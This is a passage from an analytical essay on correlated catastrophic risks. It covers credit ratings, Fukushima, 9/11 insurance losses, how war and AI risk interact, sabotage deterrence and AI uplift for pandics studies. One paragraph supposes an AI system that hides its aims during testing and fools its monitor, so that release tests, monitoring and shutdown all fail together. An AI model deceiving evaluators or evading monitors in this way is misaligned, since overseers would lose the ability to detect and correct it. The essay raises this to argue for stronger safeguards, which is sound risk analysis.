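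The agencies also broke their own rules. Griffin and Tang studied 916 CDOs and found that the AAA tranches would on average have earned only BBB if the rating agency had followed its own model and default standards. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) put more of the blame on the models, which did not account for defaults rising together across the economy. They doubt that issuers shopping for lenient agencies explains much, since more than 80 percent of tranches had ratings from at least two agencies.

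How the agencies divided their work made the common cause easier to miss. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie, 2011) describes how one group of analysts rated mortgage securities without explicitly considering correlation. A separate group then rated the CDOs, taking the first group's ratings as given and treating the securities much like company bonds. Neither group was responsible for working out how a single fall in house prices would affect the whole structure.

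The journalist Felix Salmon blamed Li's formula in a 2009 article for *Wired*, but MacKenzie and Spears think this verdict needs qualifying. The agencies had only partly moved from older models to Li's version by the time of the crisis. The bank departments that relied on it most traded company debt, and their losses were large but did not threaten the banks' survival. A Gaussian copula does understate how often extreme losses coincide, but the agencies' inputs would have caused trouble in almost any model. Some bankers also exploited the ratings by using software to find the pools with the highest returns that would still earn an AAA rating, which tended to select the risks that the agencies had underestimated.

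Coval and colleagues report that issuance of structured products in the United States fell from about $100 billion a quarter at its peak to less than $5 billion a quarter in early 2008. In 2010 Congress told federal regulators to stop relying on credit ratings in their rules. Traders mostly kept the Gaussian copula but dropped its assumption that creditors always recover about 40 percent of a defaulted debt. Instead, they let that share fall when the economy is weak, because the same recession that causes defaults also lowers what creditors get back.

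### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake off north-eastern Japan cut the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant off from the electricity grid. The three reactors that were running shut down as intended, but reactor fuel can still melt days after a shutdown unless pumps keep cooling it. Emergency diesel generators started, to power the pumps. About 50 minutes later, a tsunami roughly 14 metres high flooded the site, and only one of the 13 generators continued to supply power. It saved reactors 5 and 6, but the fuel in reactors 1, 2 and 3 melted.

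Each reactor had at least two generators so that it could lose one without harm. A spare protects well against a broken part or a blocked fuel line. But most of the generators, and much of the switchgear that connected them to the pumps, were in basements close to the sea. Two generators stayed dry but were useless because their switchgear had flooded.

At Fukushima, one earthquake brought down the power lines and caused the tsunami that disabled the backup generators. Japanese safety guidance had said that operators did not have to plan for a long power cut, because they could expect either the grid or the emergency supply to come back quickly. That would be reasonable if the two failed for unrelated reasons.

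Engineers had known since the 1970s that duplicate machines often fail together. In 1975 Karl Fleming, an American reliability engineer, proposed a simple correction, now known as the beta factor. It divides a machine's failures into those that affect it alone and those that disable all the similar machines at once. If each machine fails with probability q, and a share β of its failures are of the shared kind, then the chance that two machines both fail is

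βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If two generators each fail to start 1 time in 100, and their failures are independent, both fail 1 time in 10,000. If a tenth of each generator's failures instead come from a cause that stops both, shared causes stop both 1 time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.01), and separate failures coincide only about 1 time in 12,000. In total, both fail about 1 time in 925, nearly 11 times as often as under independence.

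| Number of generators | Chance that all fail if independent | Chance that all fail if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 925 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 999 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the last column, a third generator helps slightly and a fourth hardly at all, because adding identical machines doesn't protect against a failure that disables all of them. Making the machines less alike works better. If only 1 percent of failures were shared, two generators would both fail about 1 time in 5,000, a lower rate than any number of generators achieves in the table's last column. The generator that survived at Fukushima, unlike most of the others, was cooled by air instead of seawater and stood on higher ground.

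The correction would still have missed most of the danger. Engineers usually estimate β from records of ordinary shared failures, such as contaminated fuel or the same maintenance mistake on every machine, and these records contain very few large floods. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a plant loses its grid connection once every ten years and its two generators both fail 1 time in 925 when needed. It would then lose all power about once in 9,000 years. Including a flood that disables everything once in 1,000 years would raise that to about once in 900 years, ten times as often.

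It is hard to say how much assuming independence contributed to the Fukushima accident, because the plant's owner, TEPCO, had also underestimated how high a tsunami could be. It had prepared for one of about 6 metres. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a wave could reach 15.7 metres, but managers asked for more research instead of building new defences. A high enough wall could have protected the generators even in their basements. The Onagawa plant was closer to the epicentre but stood on higher ground, and it shut down safely.

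Japan gradually took all its reactors out of service and set up a new regulator in 2012. The following year, the regulator required stronger protection against tsunamis and backup power supplies that a single event could not disable all at once. In the United States, the NRC ordered nuclear plants to prepare for losing all normal and emergency power. Plants bought portable pumps and generators, and the industry opened depots in Memphis and Phoenix that can send more. A flood at a plant is very unlikely to reach equipment in another state.

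### The attacks of 11 September 2001

Insurers divide their business into lines, such as property, aviation and life insurance. Before 2001, they paid close attention to hurricanes and earthquakes that could damage many buildings at once, but much less to disasters that could affect many lines. American commercial policies generally covered terrorism at no extra charge, because insurers thought a very large attack was too unlikely to price separately.

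The hijackings on 11 September led to claims in almost every line of insurance. The Insurance Information Institute, an American industry body, estimated the losses as follows, in 2001 dollars.

| Type of insurance | Loss |
|---|---|
| Business interruption | $11.0 billion |
| Property other than the twin towers | $6.0 billion |
| Liability other than aviation | $4.0 billion |
| The twin towers | $3.6 billion |
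| Aviation liability | $3.5 billion |
| Workers' compensation | $1.8 billion |
| Life | $1.0 billion |
| Cancelled events | $1.0 billion |
| Aircraft | $0.5 billion |
| Total | about $32 billion |

Property damage on the ground made up less than a third of the total, so an insurer that checked only how many buildings it covered in lower Manhattan could have missed most of its possible loss. Many of the other claims were tied to the same location. The people who died at work had life insurance and workers' compensation, and their employers had insurance against having to close. Insurers' investments lost value at the same time. When the New York Stock Exchange reopened after nearly a week, the Dow Jones index fell 14 percent in five days.

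Reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, paid about two-thirds of the losses from the September 11 attacks. Buying reinsurance had reduced each insurer's own risk, but the reinsurers had taken on parts of the same risk from many insurers. One of the companies that failed was Taisei, a Japanese insurer in a pool that reinsured airlines around the world. It could have absorbed the loss from one crash, but the hijackers destroyed four airliners in one morning.

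Warren Buffett, whose company Berkshire Hathaway owned one of the largest reinsurers, admitted in his next letter to shareholders that it had overlooked or dismissed the possibility of large losses from terrorism. It had based its prices on past claims rather than on what it could lose. He wrote that sound insurers "ceaselessly search for possible correlation among seemingly-unrelated risks".

Insurers had not published a probability for such a combination of claims, so there is no forecast to compare with the outcome. After adjusting for inflation, the loss was about two-thirds larger than the previous record, set by Hurricane Andrew in 1992. This was the mildest of the three failures because the American insurance industry as a whole had enough capital to pay.

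The attacks also led to a long legal dispute over whether the destruction of the two towers was one event or two. The leaseholder had insurance of about $3.5 billion per occurrence and claimed twice that amount. Some insurers had limited their losses in advance with a contract that clearly defined a single occurrence as all losses from one cause or a series of similar causes, and a jury held that they owed only one payment. Another jury found that the attacks were two occurrences under other insurers' contracts. The leaseholder eventually received about $4.6 billion.

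Reinsurers soon began to exclude terrorism, and most American states let insurers do the same until Congress created its backstop in 2002. Modelling firms built the first catastrophe models for terrorism. Insurers started drawing a circle around each landmark, adding up everything they covered inside it across all lines of insurance, and counting the people who worked in each building. They still can't estimate the chance of an attack with much confidence, but they can limit their losses from any one attack.

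### Do these lessons apply to terminal catastrophes?

In all three cases, the worst outcome required many failures at once. The senior tranches could fail only if many borrowers defaulted, the reactors were in danger only if their backups failed together, and insurers could easily cover losses in a single line of business. Assuming independence therefore made each system look safer than it was.

When a single failure is enough, the same assumption has the opposite effect. The two bonds that Coval and colleagues describe show both effects.

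| | Defaults are independent | Bonds always default together |
|---|---|---|
| Senior claim fails | 1% | 10% |
| Junior claim fails | 19% | 10% |

A junior claim on two bonds fails if either bond defaults, so its owner is better off if the defaults tend to coincide. Similarly, any one terminal risk is enough to cause a terminal catastrophe, so treating positively dependent terminal risks as independent overstates the total risk.

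Some investors have lost money because failures did not coincide. In early 2005, several hedge funds were selling insurance against losses on junior tranches of company debt and buying insurance on the tranches just above them. This protected the funds against a general decline in companies' finances, but not against trouble at one or two companies. In May, Standard & Poor's lowered General Motors and Ford to junk status while the rest of the economy was healthy. The price of insurance on the junior tranches rose, the price on the middle tranches fell, and the funds lost heavily on both positions.

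The claim that assuming independence overstates total risk depends on the marginal probabilities being right. The mortgage case shows how one missing cause can distort those probabilities too. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that house prices rise in nine decades out of ten. In those decades, each of two bonds has a 5 percent chance of default, independently of the other. In the remaining decade, prices fall and each bond has a 55 percent chance of default. Averaged over all decades, each bond's chance of default is 10 percent.

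| | Each bond defaults | Both default | At least one defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate from good decades only, assuming independence | 5% | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Estimate from all decades, assuming independence | 10% | 1% | 19% |
| True chance | 10% | 3.25% | 16.75% |

An analyst who knows the overall default rate but assumes independence puts the chance of at least one default too high, at 19 percent. An analyst who has seen only good decades puts it far too low, at 9.75 percent, even though both have overlooked the same link between the bonds. The figures would be the same if the bonds were two terminal risks and the fall in house prices were a breakdown of international cooperation. Forecasters who assume a peaceful world when estimating the risks from AI and from a pandemic would make the second analyst's mistake. Correcting for the overlap between the two risks would lower their total,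 which is already too low.

Fukushima is a closer match for dependence among the safeguards against a single risk. An AI misalignment catastrophe might happen only if several safeguards fail, such as the tests before a system's release, a second system that monitors it and people's ability to shut it down. If each fails 20 percent of the time when needed, and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.8 percent of the time. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures are shared by all three, Fleming's correction gives 2.6 percent, more than three times as much. The share could easily be larger, because an AI system able to hide its aims during testing might also be able to fool the monitor. Assuming that safeguards fail independently can therefore make the AI risk look too small.

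These three cases can't be used to estimate how often independence is a bad assumption, because people remember them for going wrong. Insurers, for example, rightly treat most house fires in different cities as independent. The cases also don't provide a correlation to use for AI and war, since the correlation between mortgages or generators has no bearing on either.

The methods people adopted afterwards are more useful. A floor plan showed which generators were in basements, and sorting insurance policies by address showed what one attack could destroy. Neither step required estimating a correlation. Sorting the loans by their assumptions would have shown that almost all depended on rising house prices. For catastrophes, an analyst could list the conditions that keep each risk low, such as working communication between rival governments, and look for conditions that appear under several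 risks. Such links look more obvious in hindsight than they were, and a long enough list would connect almost every risk. The analyst would still have to show that losing a condition makes each catastrophe more likely, and by how much.

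## Does war make AI more dangerous, and does AI make war more likely?

Peace between the great powers may help keep AI risk low. The wars that matter here are those that industrial civilisation survives, because people would go on building AI during and after the fighting.

AI may also make war more likely. The two links need separate evidence because a measure can weaken one without affecting the other. For example, a hotline between two governments might stop a dispute over an AI project from turning into a war, but it would not make either government test its AI systems more carefully once a war had started.

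### How much risk comes from war?

Ord attributed about a tenth of total risk, or 1.7 percentage points, to great-power war. He explained to Wiblin and colleagues that countries would cooperate more and build fewer weapons without it. He used the term broadly and was willing to count the Cold War. He wanted people who worry about extinction to take diplomacy between America and China as seriously as work on asteroids, which pose far less risk. But he feared that the idea of a risk factor would draw people into popular causes where one more person makes little difference.

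Ord gave no figure for total risk in a century that includes a war, but one can calculate it from his other figures and an estimate of how likely war is. *Can a war cause human extinction* quotes the researcher Stephen Clare, who puts the chance of direct conflict between great powers this century at about 45 percent, and the chance of a war at least as bad as the Second World War at about 10 percent. The table shows what total risk would have to be, with and without a war, to fit Ord's figures.

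| Wars responsible for Ord's tenth | Chance of such a war | Total risk without one | Total risk with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any direct conflict between great powers | 45% | 15% | 18.7% |
| Only wars as bad as the Second World War or worse | 10% | 15% | 31.7% |

A war raises total risk by a quarter in the top row and more than doubles it in the bottom row. The calculation combines two people's guesses and doesn't separate out the added risk that comes from AI. 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* puts the chance that war directly causes an existential catastrophe in the next century between 0.05 and 2 percent. Direct destruction would account for all of Ord's 1.7 points at the top of that range, with none left for war's effect on AI, while at the bottom nearly all of them would come from war's effect on other risks.

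### Haste, secrecy and lost inspections

Competition already gives AI developers a reason to hurry. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that rivalry leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks commercial developers are doing this now, and expects each cut corner to do more harm as the systems become more capable. His essay appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania.

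War would make it riskier for states to be cautious about AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivalry makes states more tolerant of the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that using an untested system carries a 5 percent chance of losing control of it. Leaders at peace can wait a year for more tests and lose little, but leaders at war may go ahead if they believe that waiting would raise their chance of defeat by 20 percentage points.

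Scientists faced a choice of this kind during the Second World War, when some of those building the American bomb feared that the first nuclear test might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans. They thought this unlikely but worried that their calculations had missed something, and as far as anyone knows, nobody told the president. Wiblin and colleagues add that similar fears were one reason Hitler stopped pursuing a bomb, so even a government at war may hold back. The American case shows that people in a secret wartime project can put all of humanity at risk without asking political leaders, but we can't tell from one case how often they would, or whether the same scientists would have been more careful in peacetime.

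A war would also interrupt work on inspections. Brundage thinks rivals could check each other's AI projects partly by tracking computing power, because few companies make the best chips and large data centres are easy to see. Tracking alone would not be enough, since one country can run a data centre inside another, the same chips have many uses, and better algorithms get more out of each chip. Inspectors would also need some access to the AI systems themselves. Brundage suggests building up to that access with joint safety research, visits between laboratories and advance notice of major new models.

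Most of these measures are only proposals, so a war in the near future would mainly take away the years that governments need to build cooperation, and would destroy little that already exists. Brundage notes that earlier arms control agreements took years to research, negotiate and carry out. If the war also split the world's chip industry in two, tracking computing power would become harder and the two sides would have less reason to negotiate. A near miss, however, can encourage cooperation. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline only after the Cuban Missile Crisis showed them how easily they could misjudge each other.

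Armed forces might also put AI in charge of weapons sooner. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that even the sense of an arms race could push states to invest in autonomous weapons, neglect safety precautions and coordinate less. They offer these links as hypotheses and do not measure them. A misaligned system that controls weapons could presumably do more damage than one that only answers questions.

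A dispute in 2026 gives limited evidence of how security needs put pressure on AI developers' own restrictions. Anthropic sought assurances that its AI model, Claude, would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. A court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

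The United States was not fighting another great power at the time, and the pressure would probably be stronger if it were. But Anthropic's restrictions concerned what people may do with an obedient system, so the dispute is not evidence that the government wanted less testing for misalignment.

Nearly all the evidence of haste comes from peacetime rivalry, which may cause both war and carelessness with AI. Some effects seem to occur only in an actual war, such as the fear of imminent defeat and the end of laboratory visits.

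### A war over Taiwan

War could also slow AI down. American companies such as Nvidia supply most advanced AI chips, but they depend on TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands. Brundage names Taiwan as a possible flash point between the United States and China, and a war there could close the island's chip factories or cut them off from their customers.

Existing chips would keep working, so AI would still improve. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that developers' computing power doubles every year and better methods triple what they can do with it. Their effective computing power then grows sixfold a year, or 216-fold in three years. If a war stopped all new chips but methods kept improving at the same pace, developers would take 4.9 years to reach the same level instead of three, a delay of less than two years. But research into better methods also uses chips, so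 it could slow down too. If methods improved only twofold a year during the war, the delay would be nearly five years.

The fighting might reach data centres too. The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in the same collection as Brundage, thinks either side in a Taiwan war might attack the other's AI industry to pressure its government or weaken its economy and armed forces. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, agrees that attacks on American data centres would seem less outlandish once the two countries were fighting. He also notes that developers could move to hardened underground sites or spread training across many places. That would limit the delay from an attack and make inspection harder.

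AI that arrives five years late would still arrive this century, so a delay lowers AI risk only if people use the time to make AI safer, which is harder when their governments are at war. Losing Taiwan's chip factories could also hurt American developers more than Chinese ones, especially if China makes more of its own chips by then. That would narrow the American lead and leave less time for caution.

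Whether war raises AI risk on average therefore depends partly on how often it would cut off the chip supply. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that AI risk is 9 percent without a war, 14 percent after a war that spares the chip supply and 6 percent after one that cuts it off. War would then raise AI risk on average if fewer than five-eighths of possible wars cut off the supply. The share that do could be large, since Taiwan is an obvious place for a war between the United States and China to start. But the 6 percent figure depends on people using the delay well. If they didn't, and the risk after a cut-off was 9 percent or more, war would not lower AI risk on average even if every war cut off the supply.

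### Would leaders fight over a lead in AI?

AI might cause a war mainly by prompting a preventive attack, in which a state strikes now because it expects to be weaker later. Leaders might fear becoming weaker if a rival is first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people. The rival might gain new weapons, faster economic growth or a defence against nuclear missiles.

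Mueller, who co-wrote the 2025 article *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* with three others, argues that a race for AGI leads to extra wars only if it gives leaders a new motive to attack and deterrence then fails to stop them. Leaders' beliefs matter more than the technology's actual capabilities, so a false report of a breakthrough could be as dangerous as a real one. Mueller also gives reasons why China might not attack an American project. Its leaders might prefer to let the Americans go first, then steal or copy the results and put them to better use. They might also doubt that the American government could control AGI built by a private company.

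Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND collection, thinks the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when each side has to guess what the other has. She concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage thinks speed is dangerous because it encourages corner-cutting. If both are right, slowing AI development would reduce the risk of an AI accident but lengthen the period in which leaders might start a war by mistake.

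Delaney suggests that the danger of attack is greatest when AI improves at an intermediate speed. If AI improves slowly, a rival can keep up and has no reason to attack. If it improves very suddenly, the rival may not notice in time. Progress that takes months or years to produce a decisive lead gives the rival a motive and an opportunity to attack.

### Nuclear deterrence

A state has a second-strike force if enough of its nuclear weapons would survive an attack to destroy the attacker's cities. When both sides have one, neither can expect to gain by striking first. AI might undermine this deterrent by helping an attacker locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or shoot down the missiles that survived.

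The political scientist James Fearon, also writing in Kreps and colleagues, doubts that AGI could do either reliably. An attacker would have to disable almost every weapon in an operation that nobody could test under real conditions. The defender could deploy decoys, move its launchers at random and disconnect its missiles from outside networks. Missile defence would be even harder, because missiles can change course unpredictably and a state could smuggle small bombs into enemy cities instead. Delaney similarly argues that even if a superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every strategically important area) disabled most of a rival's arsenal, dozens of warheads might remain for retaliation.

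Leaders could still act on a mistaken belief that their deterrent was about to fail. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even then, since few leaders would see a benefit worth the risk. He worries more about a severe crisis in which each side fears the other will fire first. States might also respond to better AI by building more weapons or adopting riskier procedures, such as programming missiles to need no further contact after launch.

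Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders in conventional war, because attackers have to cross open ground and better sensors make them easier to hit. If both sides could break into each other's computers, commanders would also be less sure their own plans would work, which might discourage them from starting a war. He allows for exceptions. For example, better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

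AI could also make war more likely by speeding up decisions. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition and Military AI* (2023) looks at how military AI could create or worsen the risk of armed conflict or nuclear threats between the United States and China. AI that analysed warnings of an attack could give leaders more time to think, but officers might come to trust it too much, or plan for a response so fast that nobody could check the warning.

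Two events from 1962 show why speed can help or harm. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev were dangerously slow, and faster ones would have made the crisis safer. In a nuclear false alarm that year, according to an American airman whose story Wiblin and colleagues repeat, a lieutenant refused to abort a missile launch, and two airmen ran through a tunnel with orders to shoot him if he persisted. If the airman's account is true, a faster launch would have made that incident worse.

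In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI will not start a nuclear war by itself any time soon. If so, the more immediate danger is that people will make worse decisions because of what AI tells them or what they fear a rival's AI can do.

### Deterrence by sabotage

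Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of attack to keep the race under control. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert interference in model training and going as far as physical damage to data centres. Expecting this, no state would try.

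The rivals would have reason to act because the leading state could dominate them if it kept control of its superintelligence, and the AI could threaten everyone if the state lost control. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that this kind of deterrence is already the default and that governments should make it more stable. If they are right, the fear of war reduces AI risk by stopping reckless projects, and a policy that removed the fear might increase that risk.

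The first reply from RAND came from Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, sums up their objections and adds to them:

- Neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, so the threat is not credible.
- Spies are unlikely to learn enough about a rival's progress to justify a war, and there is no clear point at which to attack.
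- A state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could prevent it, so the threat might encourage states to race faster.
- Each side would watch the other so anxiously that a misunderstanding could start a war.

Mazarr also thinks the comparison with the Cold War is backwards. He argues that nuclear deterrence held because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first.

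These objections are weaker against limited sabotage. Delaney points out that computing power is currently concentrated in a few places, which makes it fairly easy to damage. An attacker could begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, showing what it would not tolerate before anyone fired a missile. Vague threats can also deter. Nobody knows exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but the possibility probably makes Russia more cautious.

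Delaney also comes closest to forecasting conflict conditional on advanced AI. He considers a case where the United States is ahead and China must decide whether to attack.

| Step | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose almost all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | about 70% |
| If so, China's attacks delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% |
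| If both happen, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% |
| All three | about 25% |

Delaney says he treats the three steps as largely independent, but multiplying their probabilities doesn't require independence, because each is conditional on the earlier steps. The figures also imply a 42 percent chance of attacks that cause a serious delay, and a 17 percent chance that such attacks happen and the United States does not back down. Neither figure is the probability of a war, since the attacks could be cyberattacks and the United States might respond by protecting its data centres and carrying on. Even so, anyone who accepts Delaney's numbers would have to think that advanced AI makes a great-power war noticeably more likely.

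Leaders might also reject a deal that would benefit both countries. The essay *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that national pride could make them unwilling to give up any sovereignty, even when coordination requires it.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) studies the race with game theory. Its simplest model is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if they cooperated. In this model, cooperation between the United States and China produces the most economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes the competition worse. The result for repeated rounds is especially discouraging, because repetition makes cooperation easier in many versions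 of this game.

Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when he adds dangers that both countries share, including misaligned AI. This suggests that convincing governments of the danger could reduce the risk of war. But it could also increase that risk, because a government that expected its rival to lose control of an AI system would have another reason to attack. Which effect is stronger may depend on whether each side can check that the other is keeping a promise to slow down.

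### Making attack pointless

Two RAND proposals from the other side of the debate rely on resilience. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each hides, disperses and hardens its own facilities. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many uneven steps, so that no single moment would seem to call for an attack, though he accepts that a sudden threshold would change this. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also favour a more resilient AI industry, together with defences against new AI-enabled weapons, rather than trying to win the race or slow it down.

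Making data centres more resilient to attack may make war less likely but AI more dangerous. Brundage's inspection plan relies on outsiders being able to find data centres, and hidden or dispersed ones would be harder to count. According to Delaney, people who want MAIM to work should favour remote data centres that an enemy can destroy without killing many people, and should accept weaker computer security so that rivals can see what is going on. Opponents of MAIM should want the reverse. Research on verification and alignment helps under either policy.

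The choice also depends on how much AI risk the threat of sabotage would remove. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 20 percent chance of a great-power war, and that AI risk is 9 percent without a war and 14 percent with one. If the threat of sabotage lowered AI risk by 2 percentage points in both cases, it would reduce total risk unless it raised the chance of war by more than 40 points. If a war also had a 5 percent chance of ending humanity directly, a 21-point increase in the chance of war would cancel the benefit.

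### What this does to the value of prevention

War probably makes AI more dangerous, because it brings haste, secrecy and the loss of inspections. The main effect in the other direction is a shortage of chips, but this mostly gives governments extra time that they would find hard to use well during a war. The evidence consists of arguments, a few historical cases and expert guesses, so even the direction of the effect could be wrong for a war over Taiwan. The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction.

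AI probably makes war somewhat more likely too, mainly by making leaders afraid of falling behind. This link is less certain, because nuclear deterrence gives leaders a strong reason not to act on that fear, and AI may help defenders more than attackers.

If war adds to AI risk, preventing war is worth more than it would seem from a list of terminal risks. With the same made-up numbers, making war impossible would lower overall AI risk from 10 to 9 percent, but reducing the chance of war from 20 to 19 percent would lower it by only 0.05 percentage points.

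The link between war and AI risk makes it more important that AI safeguards survive a war. A safeguard that halved AI risk in both war and peace would be worth 5 points, but only 3.6 if governments abandoned it as soon as they began to fight. Governments are most likely to abandon safety rules that depend on trust between rivals, and more likely to keep methods that engineers can apply quickly and in secret.

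Safety work may address only one of the two fears about a rival's AI that could lead to war. Making AI reliable removes the fear that the rival will lose control of it, but not the fear that the rival will keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. A technical breakthrough in alignment could even increase the second fear by making the rival's AI more useful as a weapon. Agreements that limit what each side builds, and let the other side verify compliance, address both fears. If such an agreement cut the chance of war from 20 to 15 percent, that alone would reduce AI risk by a quarter of a percentage point, in addition to any direct reduction from the limits.

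## Does AI make pandemics more likely?

AI could make pandemics more likely by giving more people the skills to build a dangerous pathogen. The evidence is better than for war, because researchers have asked forecasters precise questions and run a randomised trial. Most of this evidence concerns epidemics that kill at least 100,000 people. Covid-19 killed many times that number and humanity survived, so the risk of such an epidemic is not the same as terminal risk.

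### What forecasters expect

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity how likely people were to cause such an epidemic in 2028. It also asked how their answers would change if AI had gained certain abilities by early 2026. The table gives the median answers. The ten-year figures assume that the yearly risk stays constant and that the years are independent.

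| Condition | Yearly risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving problems with experiments | 1.5% | 14% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% | 12% |
| The same, with safeguards on models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 4% |

In the last row, developers keep their best models under their own control and make those models hard to trick into breaking their rules. The law also requires companies that make DNA to check their customers and orders. The experts thought these measures together would remove about 90% of the risk AI had added.

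The institute asked 22 generalists with strong forecasting records the same questions, and their answers were similar to the experts'. Generalists and experts disagree more about larger disasters. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) gives results from an earlier forecasting tournament, which asked how likely an engineered pathogen was to kill more than 1 percent of humanity, about 800 times the deaths in the institute's question. The median generalist put the probability at 4 percent by 2100, and the median expert put it at about 10 percent. For 2050, the experts' figure was more than five times the generalists'.

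OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists by April 2025, though most participants in the institute's study thought AI would not do so until after 2030. This seems to imply that the yearly risk is now 1.5 percent. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3 percent overall, and at 1.5 percent if AI matches the virologists, can't think the chance of a match is more than 20 percent, because a fifth of 1.5 is already 0.3. That person should raise their estimate to 1.5 percent after learning that AI has matched the virologists.

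Forecasters don't seem to have changed their estimates after o3's result. The institute later surveyed another 77 people about a slightly broader question, which also counted outbreaks that cause $1 trillion in damage. Their median was still 0.3 percent, according to Parry, Williams and colleagues in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Some may not have known about the result, and others may have decided that passing such a test matters less than the experts had assumed.

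### A trial with beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading AI models with the safety filters turned off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks.

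The main test was whether people could complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed all three, which is not a significant difference. More of the people with AI succeeded at growing cells (69 percent, compared with 55 percent of those without it), although this could be chance. They also tended to get further through each task before they failed.

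Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but not against a moderate one. Because so few people succeeded, the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks.

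Manual skill was part of the difficulty, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. The models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences, which beginners would have struggled to notice. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that people with limited training could use AI to match or outperform experts on tasks done entirely at a computer.

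The result surprised most of the 77 forecasters. Their median prediction was that 12 percent of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 27 percent with it. Generalists came closest, predicting 8 and 16 percent, while virologists predicted 30 and 40 percent, though these groups were small. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an epidemic, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent a year, or from about 3 to 2 percent over ten years.

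Parry and colleagues also asked the forecasters how a repeat of the trial would change their estimates. If 25 percent of people succeeded with AI and only 5 percent without it, the median estimate would rise to 0.7 percent a year. But the forecasters' median prediction was that only 7 percent of people with AI would succeed in 2026 and 11 percent in 2030.

### Newer models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and developers are more worried about their successors. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could "meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background synthesize a known weapon", and the higher one if it can replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached the lower threshold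 but not the higher.

Anthropic made the same judgement about the higher threshold for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with that judgement but doubts that the company's tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability. In one exercise, teams used the model to write scientific plans. Graders estimated that reproducing the plans without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Opus 5.5. However, no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

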